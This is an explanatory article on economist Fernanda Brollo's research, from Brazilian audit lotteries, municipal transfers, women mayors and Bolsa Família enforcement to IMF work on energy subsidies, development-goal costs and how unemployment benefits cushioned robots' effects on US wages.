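# Fernanda Brollo: from political economy research on Brazil to IMF work on automation and generative AI

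## Career from Bocconi University to the IMF

Fernanda Brollo is an economist in the Fiscal Affairs Department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Washington organisation that lends to governments in financial difficulty and advises them on economic policy. Brollo's earlier publications are mainly about Brazilian politics, especially how federal money affects local government and how politicians behave near elections. The more recent ones are mainly about social protection (public programmes that support incomes and help people into work) and how well it works when machines replace labour. They include a study of industrial robots in the United States and a co-authored 2024 IMF note on fiscal policy and generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

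Brollo received a doctorate in economics from Bocconi University in Milan in 2010, then became an assistant professor at the University of Alicante in Spain. After visiting Harvard University in 2012, Brollo became an assistant professor at the University of Warwick in England. *The Political Economy of Program Enforcement*, a 2017 working paper on Brazilian welfare by Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara, still listed Warwick as Brollo's university. The Inter-American Development Bank's author page, *Fernanda Brollo*, also lists a period as a visiting scholar in the bank's research department and includes three posts by Brollo from February to April 2018, on cash transfers, patronage and the honesty of women mayors. The *Fernanda Brollo* page in the economics index RePEc still shows Alicante and lists none of the IMF work.

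None of these biographies gives a date for Brollo's move to the IMF. The earliest dated evidence of it is a mission to Bogotá that began on 27 March 2019, so Brollo probably joined between the spring of 2018 and that month. Brollo's current title is also uncertain, because the description in which Brollo used "Senior Economist" is undated and the IMF reports discussed below list their authors without job titles.

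### Brazil's audit lottery and the 2008 paper

Brollo was still at Bocconi when the first version of *Who Is Punishing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) came out. The paper relies on an unusual programme that Brazil's federal government began in 2003, which chose municipalities by public lottery and audited their spending of federal money. Every municipality with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants took part in the lottery. The first draw picked 26 of them, and later draws picked 50 and then 60. Auditors examined records from 2001 onward, and a few months later the audit agency sent its report to all levels of government and put it on the internet. The programme went on for years, and a later study, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, counts 1,949 municipalities audited at random, many of them more than once.

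The audit reports solved a measurement problem for economists. Earlier research on corruption mostly used surveys of how corrupt people thought a country was, or accusations against individual politicians. An audit report lists irregularities, which a researcher can count. Brollo did this for 784 municipalities from the first fifteen lotteries, using categories from earlier work by the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan. Corruption included inflated invoices, forged documents, the diversion of social funds to things like cars and fuel, and rigged tenders, for instance when a firm belonging to the mayor's family had inside information about the price. Brollo classed a community oversight council that existed but did not operate as poor administration, which she left out of the count. The average municipality had 1.8 violations; 79 percent had at least one and 30 percent had three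 or more.

Because the audits were assigned by lottery, a municipality with a bad reputation was no more likely than any other to be audited. Ferraz and Finan also found no sign that auditors were more lenient toward mayors allied with the federal or state government. The count of violations is still a rough measure, because a small rigged tender counts as much as a large one. Auditors also found more violations in later audits (2.2 on average in 2005, against 1.5 in 2003), probably because those audits covered more years of a mayor's term.

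In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan had compared municipalities audited before the October 2004 local elections with those audited afterward, at the same level of reported corruption. Mayors with bad reports did worse when voters could see the reports before the election. This suggests that voters learned about the corruption and punished it. Brollo asked whether the loss of federal grants might also have contributed. Under Brazilian rules, a municipality that breaches an agreement with the federal government loses access to discretionary grants, most of which pay for visible works such as paved roads, bridges and sewers. Voters who never heard of the audit might still turn against a mayor because the roadworks had stopped.

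Only some federal money can work this way. Most of it reaches municipalities through the Fundo de Participação dos Municípios (FPM), in amounts that rise at fixed population thresholds and that the government cannot cut at will. Brollo therefore studied infrastructure transfers from 1999 to 2006, since about 78 percent of them are discretionary. The statistical model compares each municipality with its own past, after accounting for nationwide changes in each year.

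Infrastructure transfers fell after the audit report in municipalities with more than two violations. Brollo puts the fall at 26 percent, but her estimate of −0.232 on a logarithmic scale implies a fall of about 21 percent, since e^(−0.232) is 0.79. The 26 percent figure appears to be an arithmetic slip, and comes from converting +0.232 instead. This affects only the size of the cut.

Brollo also traced where in the budget process the cut happened. A local project needs an initial budget line, then authorisation by the legislature, then payment by the executive. The first two amounts did not fall after a bad audit, which is evidence against the idea that mayors with bad audits stopped applying for money. Payments fell in municipalities with two or three violations but not in those with more than three, and the paper offers no good explanation for this difference. Municipalities with a clean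 report and a mayor from the president's party received more money afterwards, and allied municipalities with bad reports seem to have escaped the penalty sooner.

Brollo used the timing of the audit reports to separate the two reasons for losing votes. The federal government makes most of these payments in December, and cuts come some time after an audit, so only municipalities whose reports came out at least 15 months before the October 2004 election could have felt the cut by then. If voters respond only to news, the effect of a report should fade steadily as it gets older, but if they also respond to lost money, the effect should reappear at 15 months.

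The data roughly fit this pattern. Each additional violation lowered the governing party's chance of re-election by 14 percent of its normal level when the report was released two months before the election, and by 18 percent when it was released six months before. Reports released eight to thirteen months before had no clear effect, but at 15 months each violation lowered the chance by 28 percent. In places without a local radio station, where news of an audit would travel badly, only the 15-month reports had an effect. Brollo concluded that voters punish corruption while the news is fresh and later punish the loss of money. In the abstract for a Boston University version of the paper, Brollo puts more stress on the loss of money and gives the central government "a very important role" in improving the quality of politicians.

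The evidence for fresh news is reasonably good and agrees with Ferraz and Finan. The evidence for the money channel is thin, because the 15-month group in the main regression has only 14 municipalities, all from the first lottery, and the radio comparison uses only part of that group. Brollo also suggests that the effect may fade because mayors with enough time before an election buy back support, unless a cut in transfers leaves them without the means. She proposed releasing all audit reports six months before an election, so that voters could act on the information without first losing roads to cuts in transfers.

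### Regression discontinuity and instrumental variables

Most of the questions Brollo studied afterwards involved money or machines that had not been distributed at random, so separating cause from coincidence required methods other than a lottery. Two such methods recur in her research.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose a school gives a scholarship to every pupil who scores 60 or more in an exam, and a researcher wants to know whether it helps pupils get to university. Pupils who score 59 and 61 are much alike, so a marked difference in how many reach university is probably due to the scholarship. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the winners were better students to begin with. The method fails if teachers raise favoured pupils' marks to get them past the cutoff, and it reveals little about pupils who score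 30 or 90. Brollo and colleagues used it in the 2020 version of their welfare paper to test whether enforcement weakens before elections where a mayor allied with the president can run again.

An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation that isolates the part of a cause not driven by the outcome. For example, comparing people who go to a gym with people who don't is a poor way to learn whether going lowers blood pressure, because the two groups differ in many other ways and some people go because a doctor has warned them about their blood pressure. Suppose a gym sends free passes to a randomly chosen half of the households in a town. If the passes raise the share of people who go by 20 percentage points, and average blood pressure is one point lower among those offered a pass than among the rest, then going to the gym lowers blood pressure by about five points (1 divided by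 0.20) for the people who went because of the pass.

The pass is the instrument. It has to change how many people go, which is easy to check. It must also affect blood pressure only through that change. Critics usually attack this second condition because the data alone cannot settle it. If the envelope also contained a leaflet about salt, for example, the estimate would be wrong.

### Work at the Fiscal Affairs Department

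The Fiscal Affairs Department deals with taxes, public spending and budgets. Its economists advise finance ministries that ask for help, train officials and publish research. Curristine and Garcia-Escribano (2016), in *Managing Government Wage and Employment*, described this work on public-sector pay, which included new data sets, further papers based on them, and a regional seminar in southern Africa. IMF loans can also carry conditions on spending policy. *Designing Expenditure Policy Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2025), an IMF working paper, reviewed 105 lending programmes with about 1,400 such conditions and advised on how to write them for areas including energy subsidies, social assistance and public wages. Brollo has worked on energy subsidies, public wages and social protection, and on the cost of the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets for 2030 that United Nations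 members adopted in 2015.

In 2019, four economists went to Bogotá, with Chadi Abdallah as head of mission, after Colombia's finance minister asked for advice on energy subsidies. In their report, *Colombia*, Abdallah, Brollo and colleagues (2019) estimated that fuel subsidies cost about 0.35 percent of GDP in 2018 and electricity subsidies about 0.3 percent. A formula tied pump prices to world prices, with a fund to smooth the changes, but politicians tended to override the formula when oil was expensive. By the end of 2018 the fund had a deficit of around 1.3 percent of GDP. The fund was outside the budget, so much of the fuel subsidy was hard to see, and many Colombians believed that none existed.

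Colombia set its electricity subsidy by the quality of a household's dwelling, including whether it had a garage, but this was a poor guide to income. About a third of the money went to households in the top 40 percent of the income distribution. The mission proposed adding a socio-economic score to the dwelling test, then relying on the score alone, and eventually paying the support as cash. It did not recommend simply abolishing the subsidy, since that would have hurt poor households badly. For fuel, it recommended a gradual end to subsidies and a pricing body that politicians could not overrule.

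Brollo led the next documented visit, to Pakistan in February 2020. In *Pakistan*, Brollo, Hanedar and Walker (2021) estimated how much the country would have to spend to make substantial progress on the Sustainable Development Goals in five sectors. They used an IMF method that estimates the cost of matching countries of similar income that already perform well. Pakistan had 22 students per teacher, compared with 15 in those countries, and 0.7 nurses and other non-doctor medical staff per thousand people, compared with 4.3. They estimated that closing these and other gaps would require extra public and private spending of 16.1 percent of GDP in 2030.

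| Sector | Extra annual spending (percent of GDP) |
| --- | --- |
| Education | 5.7 |
| Health | 5.4 |
| Roads | 2.3 |
| Water and sanitation | 2.0 |
| Electricity | 0.7 |

For comparison, Pakistan's total public and private spending on education in 2018 was 3.9 percent of GDP. The estimate is best read as the size of a gap. It assumes that Pakistan would get the same results as its better-performing peers from the same inputs, although the authors describe "ghost" teachers who draw a salary and do not teach. They finished the analysis before the effects of COVID-19 were clear.

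### Whose views IMF staff publications state

The Pakistan study appeared in the IMF Working Papers series, which publishes research in progress. A manager authorises each paper for distribution, but the paper carries a notice that its views are those of the authors and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The 16 percent figure is therefore an estimate by three named economists. The Colombia report, by contrast, is technical advice that IMF staff gave at the government's request and that Colombia was free to ignore.

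Staff Discussion Notes are closer to current policy debates. IMF staff publish policy analysis in this series under their own names to invite debate, and the views are again the authors' own. According to the IMF's *Sustainable Development Goals SDG Financing*, the Fiscal Affairs Department used the series in 2019 for its first estimates of the cost of the development goals, and later for a post-pandemic update with the African Department. The 2024 note on generative AI is also in this series, so its recommendations are those of its authors, and news reports that attribute them to "the IMF" overstate their standing.

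## Research on federal transfers, elections and corruption in Brazil

In the 2008 paper, Brollo studied grants that the federal government can withhold. Brollo then worked with Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini, all at Bocconi, on FPM transfers, which the government has to pay. Their paper, *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), examines what happens to local politics when a municipality gets more of this money for reasons unrelated to how well its mayor governs.

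The title refers to the old puzzle of why some countries discover oil and end up no better off. The usual explanation was that oil exports push up the exchange rate and hurt other industries. The four economists proposed a political explanation, in which a windfall makes incumbents more corrupt and their challengers weaker.

### Why a larger budget might corrupt a mayor

The theory starts with a mayor who has a fixed budget τ, takes an amount r for private benefit and spends the rest on public goods. Voters get g = θ(τ − r) in public goods, where θ is the mayor's competence. They see the public goods, such as schools and roads, but not the theft or the mayor's competence. Because they want a competent mayor next term, they treat good public services as a sign of competence. Stealing is limited because a mayor who steals delivers less and so looks less competent.

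A larger budget weakens the limit that voters place on a mayor's theft. Suppose voters expect a mayor to take 1 million reais. If the budget is 10 million and he takes a second million, spending falls from 9 million to 8 million, and he looks about 11 percent less competent than he is. If the budget is 20 million, the same extra theft cuts spending from 19 million to 18 million, and he looks only about 5 percent less competent. He steals more with the larger budget because the extra theft loses him fewer votes.

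The model builds on a version Tabellini had worked on with the economist Torsten Persson, and adds the decision to enter politics. High-quality candidates are more competent on average and earn more outside politics. They also lose more if an audit catches them stealing, so illicit income is worth less to them. A larger budget increases the appeal of being mayor for everyone, but most for low-quality candidates, so more of them run.

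Weaker challengers then help the incumbent. Voters in the model know that theft has increased, but they care about who will govern better next term, so they lower their standard for re-election when the alternatives are worse. The incumbent can steal more than before and still have a better chance of winning.

The prediction about theft is fairly robust, since older models in which voters are fully informed also imply it. The prediction about candidates is less secure because it depends on the assumption that better candidates lose more when caught. Brollo and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite assumption would reverse the result. The model also leaves out political parties, which strongly influence who runs.

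### The population thresholds

FPM transfers make up about 40 percent of revenue in the municipalities studied, and local taxes about 6 percent. Mayors must spend 30 percent of the FPM money on education and health and can use the rest as they like. Each state has its own pool of FPM money, which its municipalities share in proportion to a coefficient that depends on their population bracket.

Two towns in the same state with 13,500 and 13,600 inhabitants fall on either side of one of the thresholds, 13,585. The smaller town has a coefficient of 0.8 and the larger one a coefficient of 1.0, so the larger town should get 25 percent more money, although it has only 100 more people. On average, municipalities in these two brackets received about 2.5 million and 3.1 million reais a year, at 2000 prices.

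An ordinary regression discontinuity is not enough because many towns did not receive the transfers the rule prescribes. Municipalities that lost territory in the 1990s should have dropped to a lower coefficient, but lawmakers froze the coefficients, and the transition back to the normal rule lasted until 2008. The federal audit court, which sets the coefficients, also used population figures that did not always match those of the national statistics office, possibly because of manipulation. A town of 13,500 people could therefore receive the transfer meant for a town of 13,600, and a town whose officials had arranged this might well have been more corrupt to begin with.

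Towns did not always receive the amount they were due, so Brollo and colleagues used a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity. They calculated the amount each town should have received from the statistics office's population estimates, and used it as an instrument for the amount the town did receive. For each extra real a town was due, it received about 0.63 of a real. The chance of finding serious corruption rose by 1.4 percentage points for every extra 100,000 reais due, and dividing by 0.63 gives 2.2 points for every extra 100,000 reais received. This estimate applies to towns near a threshold whose funding followed the rule. It provides little information about towns that kept their extra money regardless of population.

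### Effects on corruption and candidates

The corruption data come from the first 29 audit lotteries and cover the mayoral terms that began in 2001 and 2005. Each of the 1,202 observations is one municipality in one term, and all the municipalities had fewer than 50,940 inhabitants. The broad measure counts a mayor as corrupt if auditors found any illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism, over-invoicing, diversion of funds or payments without proof. Some of these could be bad administration rather than corruption, so the narrow measure leaves out diversion and unproven payments and includes procurement violations only when they were severe, such as steering a contract to a particular firm.

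The analysis of candidates did not require audits, so it covers a larger sample of 2,877 elections in 2004 and 2008 in which the mayor ran for reelection. The figures below are from the June 2012 version of the paper.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10% more FPM money (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayors with any irregularity (broad corruption) | 79% | +4.7 |
| Mayors with a serious irregularity (narrow corruption) | 46% | +7.3 |
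| Share of audited money involved in serious irregularities | 2.07% | +0.88 |
| Opponents with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 |
| Mayors re-elected, among those who ran | 59% | +4.0 |

The 10 percent rise is only a convenient unit. The actual increases range from 33 percent at the study's lowest threshold to 11 percent at its highest.

Corruption and re-election could rise together for reasons unrelated to the theory, so Brollo and her coauthors also tested its central mechanism, that voters punish corruption less where transfers are larger. They used Ferraz and Finan's comparison of audit reports released before and after an election. When a report came out before the election, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of money involved in serious irregularities lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 percentage points. An extra 1.3 million reais of FPM money reduced this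 effect by 3.4 points. The reduction was statistically significant for the two narrow measures of corruption but not for the two broad ones. Most of it seems to come from whether mayors ran again, so party leaders may have been reacting as much as voters.

The paper has good evidence that larger transfers increase corruption and some evidence that they attract less educated challengers, but little evidence that less educated challengers lead to more corruption. The effect of transfers on corruption was smaller where opponents had more schooling, as the theory predicts, but an extra 2.6 years of schooling reduced the effect by only about 7 percent. Controlling for opponents' education hardly changed the main estimate. Larger transfers also had no statistically significant effect on the education of the mayors who won.

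### Objections and re-examinations

The most obvious threat to the design is that towns might push their population figures above a threshold. An earlier study by the economist Stephan Litschig found signs of this in the audit court's figures for 1989 and 1991. Partly for this reason, Brollo and colleagues used the statistics office's estimates, and they found no bunching of towns just above the thresholds. Towns on either side were also similar in area, region and level of development in the 1980 census. The maximum pay of city councillors rises at 10,000 inhabitants, close to the lowest FPM threshold of 10,189, but the results do not depend on that threshold. Estimates at single thresholds are noisy, and the one for serious corruption is close to zero at the fourth.

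The audits are a bigger limitation. They mostly cover projects paid for by other, earmarked federal grants, so the authors could not trace whether the additional FPM money was stolen. They found more abuse across all the audited funds in towns that received more FPM money. This fits the theory, since a mayor who fears voters less should steal more from every source, but auditors would often miss theft from the FPM money, which is unrestricted.

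A larger budget also means more contracts, which give an auditor more chances to find at least one violation. Brollo and colleagues reply that larger budgets get more auditors or more time, but this does not fully answer the objection. The share of audited money involved in serious irregularities also rose, which is a better answer. The share for the broad measure did not rise by a statistically significant amount, so I'd put more weight on the finding about serious corruption.

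Researchers also sometimes disagree on how to turn long audit reports into numbers. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used GPT-4 to classify 2,197 reports, about 185,000 pages, and compared the results with three hand-coded datasets, including the one from the transfers study. For the share of audited money involved in corruption, correlations were 0.48 to 0.71 among the hand-coded datasets and 0.44 to 0.47 between GPT-4 and those datasets. Such disagreement makes any single estimate less precise, but it would not create a false jump at a population threshold unless coders treated towns above and below it differently.

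Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, repeated the threshold analysis and again found that transfers increase serious corruption. Each additional 100,000 reais raised the affected share of audited money by an estimated 0.245 percentage points, close to the original estimate of 0.265. But Jiang found no robust effect on opponents' education or on re-election.

Jiang's paper reproduces the corruption result from much the same data but does not really test the result on candidates, so I think it is weaker evidence than a partial failure to replicate. Jiang describes the dataset as new but credits the outcome data to a source labelled "BNPT_small", which appears to be the original authors' initials and their smaller, audited sample. The original results on candidates came from the larger sample. Brollo and her co-authors had themselves reported that opponents' characteristics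 showed no jump at the thresholds in the small one.

Jiang also tried a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time between municipalities. In it, towns that received more than their entitlement had less corruption, the opposite of the main result. However, this analysis relies on departures from the rule, which the fuzzy design was meant to avoid. Jiang mentions that higher levels of government may have given extra money to cleaner towns.

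In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy?*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni trained a model to predict corruption from municipal budgets, which allowed them to study towns that auditors never visited. They replicated the link between transfers and corruption. This result is encouraging, but it is not independent evidence, because the model was trained on the original study's coding of the audits. Extra transfers may also change a town's budget in ways that raise the model's prediction of corruption even when corruption has not increased.

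### Discretionary grants and close elections

If federal money helps mayors stay in office, a president has a reason to withhold it from rivals. Brollo and Nannicini studied this in *Tying Your Enemy's Hands in Close Races*, published in the American Political Science Review in 2012. They compared discretionary infrastructure grants to municipalities where a candidate from the president's coalition narrowly won with grants to those where such a candidate narrowly lost.

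In pre-election years, mayors from the president's coalition received about one-third more in federal infrastructure transfers, and the advantage was largest for members of the president's own party. Most of the gap arose because the federal government gave less to opposition mayors who had won narrowly and were therefore easiest to unseat. This left them with fewer new roads and sewers to show voters at the next election.

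The president can withhold a grant even after the legislature has approved it. In the 2008 paper, the cuts that followed bad audits also came after legislative approval.

### Women mayors

Close elections can also help separate the effect of a mayor's sex from the effect of the kind of town that elects women. Brollo and Troiano (2016), in *What Happens When a Woman Wins an Election?*, compared towns where a woman narrowly beat a man with towns where a man narrowly beat a woman. They used 723 two-candidate races from the 2000 and 2004 elections. They excluded races with more candidates because most of the additional candidates were men, which made a male winner more likely in a close race even by chance.

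Auditors had visited the municipality in only 161 of these races. In those, the probability of at least one corrupt irregularity was 29 to 35 percentage points lower under a female mayor. Brollo later described the gap as 29 to 35 percent in a post for the Inter-American Development Bank, but the estimates are in percentage points. They are also very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 64 points for the larger one. Among all audited mayors in the sample, 78 percent of women and 85 percent of men had at least one corrupt irregularity, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

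Data on municipal jobs, which did not depend on audits, were available for 381 races. In the last year of the term, which is an election year, temporary workers' share of the workforce was 11 to 14 percentage points lower under female mayors than under male mayors. In the first year the difference was small and not statistically significant. Mayors can give out temporary jobs without an exam and take them away again, so this timing suggests that men were using them to win votes. The number of permanent staff, who have to pass an exam and are hard to dismiss, did not differ.

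The health effects were small, partly because there was little room for improvement. The share of pregnant women with at least one prenatal visit was 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points higher under women mayors, compared with an average of 97.4 percent, and the share of premature births was about 1 percentage point lower. Women mayors also brought in about 60 percent more discretionary money for capital investment. Brollo and Troiano found no clear difference in school facilities.

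Despite this, women who could run again were about 20 percentage points less likely than men to win another term. They were just as likely to run, and they did not face more opponents or better educated ones. When they ran, they raised roughly half as much in campaign contributions as men, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The authors concluded that men did better because of patronage and donations. That is plausible, but the study does not test it directly, and voters or donors may instead have treated women worse.

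In *Do Female Leaders Reduce Corruption?*, Peveri and Tricaud (2026) challenge the corruption result. They studied close elections between men and women in Brazil over two decades, measuring corruption by audit irregularities, legal sanctions, and scores predicted from municipal budgets. They found that electing a woman had no effect on corruption, whichever period, type of mayor or stage of the electoral cycle they examined. Their column about the study, *Electing women does not reduce corruption*, puts the number of close elections in the thousands.

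Peveri and Tricaud could reproduce a negative effect only in the small group of municipalities that auditors visited at random in the early terms, where incumbency was sharply imbalanced between men and women. If the men who won narrowly were more often sitting mayors and the women more often newcomers, comparing men with women partly means comparing second-term with first-term mayors. Peveri and Tricaud find that incumbents are more corrupt, so they attribute the earlier result to incumbency.

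Brollo and Troiano had checked for this problem by testing whether men and women were equally likely to face a term limit, which in practice identifies mayors already in their second term. They found no difference in close races, but they ran the test on all 723 races rather than on the 161 with audits. Even if the audits were random, the audited group could still be badly unbalanced because it is small.

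Evidence from Dahis and colleagues partly supports the incumbency explanation. In audits from 2003 and 2004, second-term mayors were more corrupt than first-term mayors in all three datasets covering those years. The difference was close to zero for 2005 to 2012, so incumbency should matter mostly for the earliest audits.

I doubt that incumbency explains the whole gap. About 83 percent of the audited mayors in the 2016 study had at least one irregularity, which leaves little room for the rate among incumbents to be 30 points higher than among newcomers. Even if it were, nearly all the men and almost none of the women would have to be incumbents for incumbency to produce the whole gap. Chance in a small sample probably explains part of it. Whatever the explanation, the newer study is the better guide to whether electing women reduces corruption in Brazil, because it covers far more elections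 and uses several measures of corruption. Its finding does not settle whether women mayors hire fewer temporary workers before elections or attract more federal grants.

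## Research on social protection, from Brazilian cash transfers to robots in the United States

The transfers and grants in the studies above went to local governments, whose mayors could spend the money well or steal it. Bolsa Família, a conditional cash transfer program that President Lula launched in 2003, pays poor families directly if they meet conditions such as sending their children to school. By the 2010s it reached about 14 million families, or some 30 percent of Brazilians, and for a very poor family with three children it was worth about 40 percent of income.

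Every child aged 6 to 15 had to attend at least 85 percent of school days each month. A first failure brought only a warning, and a second delayed the money by a month. The family lost 60 days of benefits for the third failure and another 60 for the fourth, and after the fifth it normally lost its place in the program for 18 months. The government hardly enforced these rules in the first few years. Brollo, Katja Kaufmann and Eliana La Ferrara studied what happened when it began to enforce them.

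### Penalties before elections

Families learned of a penalty when they collected their money, and the collection day depended on the last digit of an identity number, which is effectively random. In October 2008 the second round of the mayoral elections fell in the middle of the collection period. Families with a last digit from 1 to 5 learned of their penalties in the week before the vote, and the others in the week after.

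Brollo and colleagues compared postcodes within the same city where the share of families warned before the vote differed by chance. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share lowered the vote share of the candidate from the president's coalition, which averaged 49 percent, by one percentage point. Warnings that took money away had a larger effect. Sitting mayors from other parties did not lose votes, so voters seem to have blamed the president's side for the penalties.

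This natural experiment covers only 30 municipalities, because only places with more than 200,000 voters can hold a second round. The president's coalition had a candidate in 18 of them. In the first round, which took place everywhere, the authors also found that the coalition received fewer votes where enforcement was stricter, but that is only a correlation.

If penalties lose votes, a mayor allied with the president has a reason to prevent them. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so the authors used a regression discontinuity to compare mayors who could run again with mayors who could not. The first group had narrowly beaten a sitting mayor at the previous election, and the second had narrowly won re-election. Among mayors from the president's coalition, the share of beneficiaries with a warning was 0.6 percentage points lower under those who could run again, a reduction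 of about a fifth. The difference appeared only in election years, and there was none among mayors from other parties.

The authors concluded that schools were misreporting attendance. In the municipalities with lenient enforcement, schools recorded about 27 percent fewer pupils below the attendance threshold. They did not excuse a larger share of absences, and the federal ministry did not spare families whose absences it knew about. The data contain only reported attendance, so they cannot directly distinguish misreporting from a real improvement. However, misreporting better explains why the effect came from municipalities where many beneficiaries attended schools with politically appointed principals, and why it was absent in 2011, the year before an election. These figures are from the 2017 version of the paper, which Brollo and colleagues published in the Journal of the European Economic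 Association in 2020.

### What families learn from other people's penalties

A penalty may also affect families who only hear about it. In *Learning Spillovers in Conditional Welfare Programs*, Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara (2018) tested this with monthly records from 2008 and 2009 for about 480,000 households in Brazil's Northeast. They followed the same children over time and checked whether a child attended school more after classmates' families received warnings.

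When the share of classmates with warnings rose by one standard deviation, a child's chance of missing the attendance requirement fell by 1.2 percent in the following month and by 2.4 percent in the month after. Only 5.1 percent of children missed the requirement in a typical month, so even the larger effect amounts to about one more child in 800 meeting it.

Classmates share teachers and illnesses, so their attendance could move together for reasons unrelated to penalties. The authors therefore looked at the classmates of a child's siblings in other grades or schools. Warnings to those classmates' families also improved the child's attendance, by roughly half as much. The authors then used the random collection days again and found that warnings to neighbours due to collect their money on the same day reduced failures by 1.9 percent in the next month and 1.5 percent in the following month,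 even after accounting for warnings in the whole neighbourhood.

Families responded most to penalties they had not yet experienced. Those that had received one warning reacted about twice as strongly when classmates reached the second stage, a blocked payment, as when classmates reached the first. They already knew that the government sent first warnings, but a blocked payment gave them new information. Children who were only copying their classmates would have had no reason to respond differently to the two stages.

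The results still depend on school attendance records. In their other paper, Brollo and colleagues found these records unreliable in some places before elections, and 2008 was an election year. They accept that a family might respond to news of penalties by persuading a teacher to record fewer absences. They reply that such a family would still have learned about enforcement. That is true, but the child would be no better educated. They published the final version in The Economic Journal in 2020.

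Brollo's later work on social protection focuses more on whether payments are large enough. In *Strengthening Income Stabilization through Social Protection in Emerging and Developing Economies*, Brollo, Lara Ibarra and Campante Vale (2024) estimated that without the government's emergency transfer, Brazil's existing programmes would have replaced only about a quarter of the income households lost in the pandemic. In *Challenges Facing SSNs in Emerging and Developing Economies*, Brollo, Coady and colleagues (2024) found that safety nets reduce poverty more in some developing countries than in others mainly because their governments spend more on them.

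### Measuring exposure to robots

*Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation* (Brollo 2024), a sole-authored IMF working paper from May 2024, examines whether American workers lost less from industrial robots in states with generous benefits. The 2024 note on generative AI also uses its results.

The United States suits the question because each state sets its own benefits, whereas most countries have one set of rules. Brollo compared commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people live and work, from 2000 to 2007. This period excludes the 1990s, when robots spread at about half the later rate and differences between states were harder to detect, and the years after 2007, when the financial crisis changed the benefits.

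The measure of exposure to robots comes from *Robots and Jobs* (2020) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. For each industry, they took the national rise in robots per thousand workers and subtracted the part that reflected growth in the industry's output. They then added up these figures for each zone, weighting each industry by its share of local employment. Suppose carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A zone with 20 percent of its jobs in car plants then has an exposure of 2, and a zone with 5 percent has an exposure of 0.5. The measure is a prediction based on the local mix of industries, not a count of robots in local factories.

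American industries may buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs, such as a shortage of workers. Brollo therefore followed Acemoglu and Restrepo in using an instrumental variable, which replaces each American industry's robot growth with growth in the same industry in European countries that adopted robots earlier. A labour shortage in Ohio should not affect how many robots French or Swedish carmakers buy, but a better welding robot will appeal to carmakers everywhere. The method fails if something else affected the same industries on both continents. Brollo controls for one obvious candidate, competition from China.

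### The regression

To find out whether benefits changed the effect of robots, Brollo estimated an equation that, in slightly simplified notation, is:

ΔY = βR + δG + α(R × G) + γX + ε

- ΔY is the change in a commuting zone between 2000 and 2007, either in the share of people with a job, in the logarithm of average hourly wages or in the poverty rate.
- R is the zone's exposure to robots, and β is the effect of one more robot per thousand workers in a state with less generous benefits.
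- G equals 1 if the state's benefits were above the median for all states and 0 if they were not. Its coefficient, δ, is the difference between the two groups of states at zero exposure.
- R × G is the interaction. Its coefficient, α, is the amount by which generous benefits change the effect of robots, so the full effect in a generous state is β + α.
- X stands for the zone's other characteristics, with coefficients γ. They include population, age, education, race, manufacturing employment, routine jobs and exposure to Chinese imports.
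- ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

The paper's main estimate is α. Brollo does not interpret δ, because wages in states with generous benefits could have grown faster or slower for many reasons. R × G also needs an instrument because it contains R, so Brollo used European robot adoption multiplied by G.

Brollo measured the generosity of unemployment insurance in 2000 as the maximum weekly payment times the maximum number of weeks. States typically replaced about half of a worker's previous wage, up to that weekly maximum. For social assistance, she used the largest monthly payment to a family of three with no income under Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main American cash programme for poor families. Sorting states into two groups makes the results easy to read, but it treats a state just above the median the same as the most generous one.

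### Results for jobs, wages and poverty

| Outcome | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Difference where benefits were generous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people with a job | −0.6 percentage points | None from unemployment insurance |
| Average hourly wage | −0.8% | Unemployment insurance removed about two-thirds of the loss |
| Poverty rate | +0.3 percentage points | Social assistance offset the rise |

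Robot use grew by roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period. The effects are relative to other commuting zones, so they don't measure how many jobs robots destroyed nationwide. They include knock-on losses at local shops and services.

To illustrate the wage result, suppose one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 1.2 percent in a less generous state and by 0.4 percent in a generous one. The effect is two-thirds smaller in the generous state, and the two figures average 0.8 percent. In the equation, β would be −1.2 percent and α would be +0.8 percentage points. A worker earning $20 an hour would then earn $19.76 in the less generous state and $19.92 in the generous one. Over a year of 2,000 hours, the worker would lose $480 in the first and $160 in the second.

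Generous unemployment insurance seems to have helped mainly workers without a college degree. Brollo suggests that they rely on it more when they lose a job. She was not surprised that the insurance saved no jobs, since temporary payments are unlikely to raise local demand, or discourage people from working, for as long as seven years.

Unemployment insurance did not remove the rise in poverty, which equaled about 3 percent of the 11.3 percent poverty rate. Social assistance did, but perhaps partly because the official poverty rate counts cash benefits as income. Larger payments can therefore lift some families above the poverty line even if their job prospects are no better.

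### Did generous benefits cause the difference?

States with generous benefits also tend to differ in other ways, such as their labour laws. Brollo argues that such a difference could explain the results only if it reduced the wage loss from robots without changing the job loss. She also reports that the results hold when each state has its own intercept, which removes the effect of anything that changed wages equally across a state.

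The reply rules out some alternative explanations but not all of them. A state intercept cannot account for a law that changes how wages respond to robots. A high minimum wage might have this effect by keeping the lowest wages from falling, and workers without degrees would gain most. Economists would usually expect a wage floor to reduce employment, which is Brollo's point, but the reduction could be too small to detect. Minimum wages also affect robot use. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to its average. Brollo's list of controls does not include minimum wages.

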